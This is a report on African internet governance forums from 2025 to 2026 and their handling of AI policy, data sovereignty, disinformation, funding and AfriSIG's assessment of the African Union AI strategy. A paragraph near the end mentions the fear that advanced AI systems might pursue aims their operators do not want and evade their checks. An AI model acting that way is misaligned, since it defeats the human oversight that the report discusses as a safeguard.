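Research ICT Africa and IMS, an organisation that supports independent media, held the roundtable on information integrity on 29 May. They blamed election disinformation mainly on the design of commercial platforms. In their account, platforms sell targeted advertising and use algorithms that maximise attention, malicious actors exploit both, and generative AI amplifies the resulting disinformation. A law that dealt only with AI-made fakes would therefore leave the main cause in place.

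They also thought people need the literacy and the means to use accurate information, as well as access to it. They proposed a coalition of fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and civil society groups that could analyse data and make it understandable before and during an election. The roundtable was part of a research project on such coalitions. Participants were to map the threats in their own countries, as the project had done during Ghana's recent elections. The two organisations would use the results for further tracking, and they promised a report on the discussion.

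On the published timetable, the roundtable overlapped with the start of the parliamentary track, where parliamentarians discussed almost the same subject. IGF's *Parliamentarians Empowering Africa's Digital Future* (2025) records the results of that discussion. The speakers, who included the Kenyan senator Catherine Mumma, agreed that people were using technology to distort information and that this hurt female politicians in particular. They encouraged parliamentarians to update electoral laws, consider laws against online gender-based violence, and work with governments and others on national guidelines about hate speech and disinformation.

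Such laws are hard to write without giving governments a tool against their critics. Members discussed this in a session on cybercrime and free expression, whose organisers warned that rules on content, surveillance and platform liability can endanger both expression and access to information. Members wanted clear, fair and lasting rules. But the IGF's summary does not define disinformation or specify who should decide what counts as false, and those choices would determine whether a law protects or restricts speech.

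### From national data control to shared rules

The members of parliament in Abuja had wanted to protect national data while letting it cross borders. In Dar es Salaam, a panel on a "trusted pan-African data space" put more emphasis on sharing data. The organisers wrote of an urgent need to move beyond "siloed data sovereignty and rigid protectionist regimes" towards cooperation under common rules.

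They did not propose one law for the whole continent. Regional blocs would turn the African Union's Data Policy Framework into their own instruments, and the blocs' rules would then have to work together. According to the programme:

- the East African Community was preparing a data governance strategy and drafting a regional bill on data protection and privacy;
- ECOWAS, the West African bloc, was revising its existing act on personal data to bring it closer to the framework;
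- the Southern African Development Community was shaping a data strategy meant to replace restrictive rules with responsible use, and reviewing its model law on electronic commerce.

The digital trade protocol of the African free-trade area, which has annexes on data transfers and digital payments, would link the three regional systems. If this worked, a developer could train a system on health records or speech from several countries without satisfying a different law in each one. But each country's regulator would have to rely on regulators elsewhere to protect its citizens' data, and many data protection authorities are new or short of staff. The three systems could also recreate the old divisions on a larger scale. A speaker from the floor in Lillestrøm worried that the many organisations helping governments with data policy use different frameworks and may leave neighbouring countries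 with incompatible laws.

Other organisers still appealed to sovereignty to rally support. A panel on 31 May discussed African app stores, payment systems and servers, and how Africa could defend itself against foreign data laws and trade barriers. The two panels may be compatible, because African states could open their data to one another while setting tougher terms for outsiders. They would have to agree on those terms, and the programme shows no sign that they have.

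### What the parliamentary track wanted on AI

More than 20 members of parliament from 16 countries attended the forum and its parliamentary track. At their session on "truly inclusive" AI governance, Mpho Moyo and Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa discussed unequal digital access, the exploitation of people's data and the need for laws that suit different African conditions.

The IGF's summary lists five suggestions. Members should review existing laws and consider drafting an AI bill to prevent harm. They should explore policies that encourage ministries to share data with one another, which would improve AI development and public services. National statistics offices should rethink their indicators to capture more of the population. An interest group should pass research on to policymakers, and African engineers should work on cheaper internet access, for example through affordable smartphones.

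The suggestion about statistics could reduce algorithmic bias, because official surveys can miss informal workers or speakers of small languages. The AI bill goes further than the discussion in Riyadh, where a Malawian member said only that legislators might be ready to act on AI. But the summary does not specify which harms the bill should prevent. The data-sharing proposal also includes no safeguards, although members had asked for data protection measures in an earlier session.

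The IGF also pointed members to a 90-minute course on AI policy from UNECA and Google, which covered how to capture AI's economic benefits and included an "AI Policy Blueprint". Google was helping to teach the people who would write rules it had an interest in, as Microsoft had done with its workshop in 2022.

### AI in the Dar es Salaam Declaration

The forum adopted the Dar es Salaam Declaration at its close. Talk Africa (2025) described the forum's outcomes as Africa's consolidated contribution to the global IGF. In Lillestrøm, the permanent secretary summarised the Declaration as nine challenges and 13 main commitments, followed by some broader aims. Most of the challenges roughly correspond to a commitment.

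| Challenge | Closest commitment |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and connectivity | Invest in networks and extend broadband to remote areas |
| Internet addresses | Stabilise AFRINIC, the body that allocates them in Africa |
| Exclusion of women, refugees, disabled people and others | Run inclusive digital literacy programmes |
| Fragmented regulation | Harmonise laws, with a focus on AI and data protection |
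| Education and skills | Add AI and other advanced technologies to school curricula |
| Cybersecurity | Harmonise national and regional frameworks |
| Weak coordination and no common African position | Coordinate better within Africa for global meetings |
| Too little local content | Support content in African languages |
| Unreliable electricity | Modernise power systems and use renewable energy |

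AI comes up in two commitments, one on regulation and one on teaching. The participants proposed to develop the rules partly through regulatory sandboxes open to all stakeholders. The permanent secretary's summary included a general promise to protect people from discrimination in digital technologies, but it did not mention bias in AI, African datasets or dependence on foreign systems. He was short of time and gave only the key points, so the full text may contain more. The Abuja communiqué contained more on AI. AI was plainly not the main topic of the summary, and The BizLens' *14th African Internet Forum adopts resolution on rural internet access* (2025) led its report of the closing with rural access.

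This is reasonable for a continent where most people are still offline, but it means the attention AI received in the programme did not carry over into the commitments.

### The complaint that nobody carries out the recommendations

The Lillestrøm session was the African Union's open forum, held on 25 June 2025. Adil Suleiman of the African Union Commission said the Commission would work on an implementation plan for the AI strategy, a framework for monitoring it, and a study of AI's effects on African economies, security and democracy. The implementation plan Waleed Hamdi had mentioned in Riyadh apparently did not yet exist.

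Participants complained about the lack of follow-up on the forum's results. Anriette Esterhuysen, an organiser of AfriSIG, said that every African IGF had produced excellent outputs but that nobody checked whether anyone was implementing them. She warned that new proposals often came at the expense of existing ones. The chair of Nigeria's national forum had checked and found that nobody had formally sent it the declarations. He wanted the organisers to write to every national and regional forum, explain what each was supposed to do, and then follow up.

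Mactar Seck of UNECA largely agreed. He said that nobody has to carry out what an IGF's participants recommend, and that a declaration is a commitment, not a resolution. He proposed submitting the Dar es Salaam Declaration to the African Union's ICT ministers in October or November 2025. If they adopted it, it would become a common African position, which governments could implement and report on the following year. The Declaration's drafters had separately proposed a continental monitoring system with a yearly report to the AfIGF.

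Tobias Thiel of GIZ, the German development agency, asked how African institutions would pay for so many initiatives while donors were cutting their budgets. Suleiman answered that African governments would have to contribute more and bring in private companies. He mentioned a proposed levy of 0.02% of GDP, which too few countries had accepted. Sorene Assefa asked donors to fund the AfIGF secretariat as a permanent institution, because it has to keep working between forums.

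The ministers probably did not adopt the Declaration. In June 2026, the most recent entry in the African Union's news list for their committee was from August 2024, though the list may be out of date. Adoption would have given the text more authority, but even the Malabo Convention, a binding treaty, had only 17 ratifications by Suleiman's count. In response, the Declaration provided for another committee to find out why so few countries had ratified the convention.

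## The 2026 forum in Accra and the test of the African Union's strategy

In 2025, an AfriSIG organiser complained that nobody checked whether the forum's results were put into practice. Participants in the 2026 school, held in Accra, Ghana, from 27 October to 1 November, took on a related task and assessed the African Union's AI strategy as its first phase was ending. They examined the text, not what governments had done with it, and intended their conclusions for the forum that opened on 2 November.

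APC's *AfriSIG 2026* (2026) counts 52 fellows, the school's term for its participants. It attributes the focus on AI to how quickly African governments were adopting the technology. In APC's view, many of the decisions were hasty and put modernisation and efficiency ahead of human rights, sovereignty and regional development.

### The Just AI framework

The fellows worked with the Just AI Framework of Inquiry, a set of questions linked with Research ICT Africa. Its users ask who benefits from AI, who bears its burdens and who decides. They also examine areas such as structural inequality, inclusion by design and the primacy of human rights. According to Research ICT Africa's *Learning from the Just AI Conference* (2026), the framework came out of sustained work among researchers, policymakers, civil society and technical experts.

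The approach differs from a readiness assessment like the one launched in Dar es Salaam. A country could close every gap such an assessment identifies, and foreign suppliers could still keep most of the profit while its poorest citizens suffered most of the errors.

The idea had reached the AfIGF earlier, in Wisdom Donkor's session proposal *Navigating Regional and Global Governance for a Just AI in Africa*, which was part of a Research ICT Africa project on African views of "just AI". Donkor named bias and digital dependency among the risks but did not mention the framework or its three questions, so the proposal is better seen as a forerunner of the framework than as an early use of it.

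### One clinic, three questions

Yao Amevi Sossou, a fellow who founded Benin's youth internet governance forum, describes the week in APC's *Voices from AfriSIG 2026* (2026). He asks what "inclusive" AI would mean for a mother whose clinic relies on a diagnostic model that nobody has tested on women like her. He does not develop the example further, but suppose the model reads scans for signs of disease and a foreign company developed it with data from patients elsewhere.

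The clinic benefits because the model lets its staff examine more people, even if it has no specialist. The company earns a fee and may also get new scans to improve its product. Patients who resemble the people in the original tests probably get a faster and fairly reliable diagnosis.

The harm falls mainly on the women who were left out of the tests. The model may miss their illness or lead to treatment they do not need. Nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody has measured the model's error rate for them. The clinic's overall figures could still look good if these women are a small share of its patients.

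The company chose the test data, and a health ministry or clinic manager chose the product. The mother had no part in either choice and may not know that a model was involved.

Based on these answers, one remedy would be for the buyer to require a test on local patients before signing the contract. It is still unclear whether the clinic should switch the model off in the meantime. An untested model might do more good than harm if the alternative is no diagnosis at all, but only evidence about its errors could show that.

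### How the fellows tested the strategy

The assessment was a practicum, AfriSIG's negotiation exercise. The organisers divided the fellows into groups for government, civil society, business and the technical community, among others, and gave each fellow a role. Sossou played an advocacy officer for an organisation concerned with disability and children's rights. Another fellow, a journalist with a background in African feminist movements, describes playing the chair of a parliamentary committee in Côte d'Ivoire in another post in the APC series. That fellow's group worked on parliamentary oversight, risk assessments, economic justice and data protection.

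The groups looked for gaps in the strategy, drafted recommendations and negotiated the wording line by line. They did some of this work over meals and late into the evening. They followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

On the last day the fellows adopted nine "strategic imperatives". Sossou names seven:

- human rights impact assessments
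- inclusive safeguards
- fair procurement
- data sovereignty
- sustainable financing
- military AI
- environmental resilience

The full outcome document does not seem to be online yet, so it is unclear what the fellows want done under each heading. Their agreement also proves less because they were playing roles. Having to defend a parliament's interests was good training for the journalist, but Côte d'Ivoire's parliament did not agree to anything. The imperatives bind no institution, though they show what informed people from different sectors could accept after five days.

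The list is still broader than the AI clauses of the Abuja communiqué, which did not cover military AI, procurement or the environment.

### Principles without plumbing

Sossou concludes that the strategy commits strongly to human rights, inclusion and a fair share of benefits, but offers few ways to make these commitments binding, funded or enforceable. He writes that Africa lacks "checkpoints, registers, budgets and redress".

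In the clinic, a checkpoint could be the test on local patients before purchase. The test would need a budget. A public register of AI systems would let the mother find out that the clinic uses one, and redress would let her complain and obtain compensation after a wrong diagnosis. The strategy recommends assessing systems before and after release, but this recommendation doesn't fund tests or require clinics to run them.

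Sossou reports that the fellows found it hard to test the strategy as though it were a law, because it is a high-level, non-binding document. This bears directly on the conclusion above, since an assessor who looks for enforceable duties in such a text will find few, however good it is. In her foreword to the strategy, the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy urged countries to speed up its "domestication", which means turning it into national policy and law. On this view, governments are responsible for setting up the mechanisms to carry it out.

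A fairer test is whether the drafters said who should build the mechanisms, by when and with what money. Sossou's criticism largely holds up on this test, because the strategy has a timetable but no overall budget, and it rarely names who is responsible. The fellows dealt with the difficulty by tying each finding to a section and page, and Sossou says the assessment became sharp only after they did so.

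He reports three other problems. The areas of inquiry overlapped, so the same findings came up under inequality, inclusion and human rights. Broad terms such as "marginalised groups" hid specific needs. For example, a deaf child using an educational app needs accessibility standards, which a general promise of inclusion may not produce. Five days was too short to involve affected communities properly. CIPIT had made a similar complaint about the drafting of the strategy.

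Sossou's group suggested that the framework include guidance for assessing strategies as well as laws, clearer boundaries between its areas, sample indicators, and explicit attention to children and people with disabilities. The indicators would probably help most, because without them two groups could apply the framework to the same text and reach different conclusions, with no way to tell which was right.

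The outcome document is supposed to go to the AfIGF and into the African Union's policy review. It has a better chance of being read than most forum texts, because the African Union Commission is one of AfriSIG's conveners and the strategy is due for review in 2027. AfriSIG is also linked to the African Union through its listed faculty, which includes Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who chairs the Union's cybersecurity expert group and co-wrote the African Digital Compact.

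### The forum of 2 to 5 November

The fifteenth AfIGF met under the theme "Advancing Africa's Digital Future Through Innovation, Inclusion, and Trust". Its call for sessions listed eight sub-themes, with AI and emerging technologies first and digital sovereignty last (Africa Internet Governance Forum, 2026).

The host government had raised expectations. *Ghana deepens AfIGF 2026 preparations* (2026), from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, quotes the minister, Samuel Nartey George, as saying the forum would "drive actionable outcomes" as well as bring people together. In his *Opening Remarks* at the same launch in May, he said AI was among the issues central to Africa's development, competitiveness and "digital sovereignty".

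George had attended AfriSIG in 2023 as a member of parliament and had reported in Kyoto on the Abuja forum. Three years later he was the minister responsible for hosting the forum in Accra. His career shows how participants can later gain the power to act on what they learned, though it does not show that the school changed Ghana's policy.

On 3 November he urged African countries to negotiate together on digital matters. "A divided Africa is easy to ignore," he said, according to *Sam George Urges Africa to Speak With One Voice* (2026). Much like the organisers in Dar es Salaam, he wanted Africa to help shape the rules for new technologies instead of adopting those written elsewhere. He said unity did not require identical policies in every country.

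At least two sessions in Accra dealt with AI governance. TechHer, a group concerned with women and technology, held a panel on governing AI before bias becomes policy. Sossou spoke there and repeated the school's message about checkpoints and budgets, so at least one fellow brought the assessment to the forum. In the other session, two researchers from the University of Bremen in Germany gave a short talk on a pan-African approach to AI governance.

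The Africa Youth IGF met on 2 November. According to the forum's page, *Africa IGF 2026*, it was meant to put young people at the centre of discussions about Africa's digital future. The page lists AI first among the subjects, which also included cybersecurity, online safety and digital rights. Abubakari Saddiq Adams, an IT consultant who took part, argues in CircleID's *Africa Youth IGF* that political leaders often come to youth forums to speak rather than listen, and that inviting young people does not mean their contributions will affect decisions. His criticism is of youth forums in general, though he says the Accra meeting brought it into focus. What the young participants wanted on AI is less clear than in 2024, when the youth forum's representative reported a demand for local languages.

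The organisers also announced the first African Judicial Dialogue on Internet Governance, a track for judges. CADE's *AfIGF 2026 opens call for session proposals and speakers* (2026) lists judges among the groups with their own space on the first day, along with children, members of parliament and newcomers. The addition makes sense because the African Union wants governments to begin by applying existing laws to AI, so judges will have to decide what a data protection or consumer law means for an automated decision. No account of the judges' discussions has been found.

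The Accra forum does not seem to have issued a communiqué yet. On 18 November, almost two weeks after the close, the forum's website listed one for 2025 but none for Accra. For now, the imperatives adopted at the school, which are the work of 52 fellows and not of the forum, are the closest thing to an agreed text on AI from the 2026 meetings.

### Where data is kept and who controls it

Sossou writes that he used to associate "sovereignty" with data localisation. AfriSIG presented sovereignty to him as data justice, the idea that African communities should control how their data is collected and moved and choose who profits from it.

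The difference matters for the long-running argument over local storage. Supporters can argue that data held inside a country is under the authority of its courts and harder for foreign governments to reach. But a server in Accra is no safer from theft than one in Dublin unless its operators have the skills, money and reliable power to protect it. Local storage can also make it easier for a government to spy on its own citizens. Sossou does not take a side on whether local storage makes data safer.

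Where data is stored also does little to determine who profits from it. A hospital could keep every record in Ghana and still sign a contract that lets a foreign company train products on them without paying. Another hospital could come closer to data justice by storing its records abroad on terms that give patients a say in how they are used and the health service a share of the income.

Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* (2026), published four months before the forum, makes an economic case for local infrastructure. It recommends regional centres that rent out the specialised chips used for AI, and "communal data trusts" that would manage data as a shared resource. Local computing would let Africans train models that work for African languages and faces. The trusts would partly settle who speaks for a community, a question that data justice leaves open. Someone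 would still have to choose the trustees, and a government or a dominant local group could take control of a trust just as a company could.

### Who pays for the debate

In Lillestrøm in 2025, Adil Suleiman of the African Union Commission wanted African governments and companies to pay more for digital policy work, while Sorene Assefa of the AfIGF secretariat appealed to donors. The fellows in Accra made sustainable financing one of their imperatives, but who should pay is still unresolved.

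Foreign money supports much of the discussion. APC, which helps to convene AfriSIG, lists public agencies from Canada, Sweden and Britain as supporters on its page about the 2026 global IGF (APC, 2026). Whitehead (2026) reports in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project* that African and European organisations began a four-year project in June 2026 to bring African values into global AI rules. The project apparently has support from the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder.

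Funders can influence which subjects people study and how long a project lasts, and work that depends on them may stop when their budgets shrink. None of this shows that donors dictate the conclusions, and the fellows' criticisms do not seem written to please them. The forum's own list of partners in 2026 was more mixed, including Ghana's communications ministry, UN bodies, two African airlines and several internet organisations. It included no large AI developer, although Microsoft and Google had both helped to run AI training linked to earlier forums.

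### Work

Employment seems to have remained a minor subject. Sossou mentions decisions about jobs as one area where people need to supervise AI properly, but does not discuss job losses.

The Bremen researchers, Adio-Adet Dinika and Imane El-Qochairi, gave a talk on a project called AI-PANAFRICANISM. According to their research institute, they stressed the importance of African countries working together to govern AI (ZeMKI, 2026). The institute's short announcement does not mention labour. The project may be the four-year one that began in June, since the aims are similar, but this is unconfirmed.

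Research ICT Africa was more direct in its July essay, calling for harmonised protection for the growing number of African "algorithmic workers". The term probably covers people who label data for AI companies and those who take orders from an app. Common rules would make it harder for companies to move such work to whichever country protects workers least. But the essay is not a statement by the forum, and it covers working conditions, not the jobs AI might replace.

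### What came closest to AI safety

The school covered the use of AI in armed conflict, and the fellows made military AI one of their nine imperatives. Sossou does not say whether the fellows wanted a ban on some weapons, limits on their use or only better supervision.

Governments and companies often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Sossou learned at the school why this may not be enough. When a system shows a confidence score of 87.5%, he writes, people stop questioning it. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

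This is dangerous because even if the score is accurate, one in eight results that carry it will be wrong. A doctor who approves 80 such results, or an officer who approves 80 such targets, will be wrong about ten times. If the developers never tested the system on people like those it is used on, the score may be too high, and the reviewer has no good reason to believe it despite its precision.

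Sossou wants oversight to be "meaningful", whether the decision concerns a loan, a job or the use of force. Reviewers would need time to check the system's result, information beyond its score, and the authority to reject the result without being punished for delay. These conditions are hardest to meet in combat. An organisation could also track how often its reviewers overrule the system and how often they were right to do so. If they almost never overrule it, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving its results without properly checking them.

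In Sossou's example, the system does what its designers built it to do, but human control fails because people defer to it. Researchers on frontier AI also fear that a system might pursue aims its operators do not want or evade their checks. A reviewer who accepts an ordinary score without question would be a poor safeguard against such a system.

None of the forum's eight sub-themes named AI safety or frontier AI risk. Sossou lists the school's subjects in some detail but does not mention loss of control over advanced systems. Speakers may have raised these topics in individual sessions, since the sub-theme on AI was broad enough to include them, but the available reports do not show that anyone did.

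### Accra among the global meetings of 2026

The forum met in an unusually busy year for global AI policy. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly completed its 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society and made the global IGF permanent. The IGF had previously depended on fixed-term mandates. The AfIGF therefore has a lasting place to send its conclusions, though governments can still ignore them.

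The review may also be the clearest case so far of an AfIGF text having some effect. Talk Africa's *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration* reports that the outcome document includes priorities from the Dar es Salaam Declaration and another African declaration from Cotonou, Benin. Mactar Seck of UNECA said the document "now fully incorporates African priorities", but UNECA hosts the AfIGF secretariat, so he has an interest in the forum's success. The reported priorities are also very general: digital inclusion, governance that serves development, and meaningful participation by developing countries. Many other governments wanted the same things, so the text might have included them without the Declaration.

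The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to APC's *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026). APC gave a keynote in the part of the meeting for governments. Research ICT Africa had prepared an African agenda for the Dialogue, *AI Futures*, based on the same Just AI framework that the fellows used in October. *AI Futures* argues that principles of fairness and responsibility are not enough unless negotiators also deal with power, sovereignty and the distribution of value.

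The African organisations best prepared for Geneva thus brought their own analysis rather than a position from the AfIGF. The Accra forum came four months too late to contribute one. It was better timed for the global IGF, which is due to meet in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December under the theme "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence". APC says the organisers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries, and the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 schedule* (2026) lists 359 sessions. With so many sessions, a short, specific set of demands on AI would have a better chance of being noticed than a general appeal for African unity.
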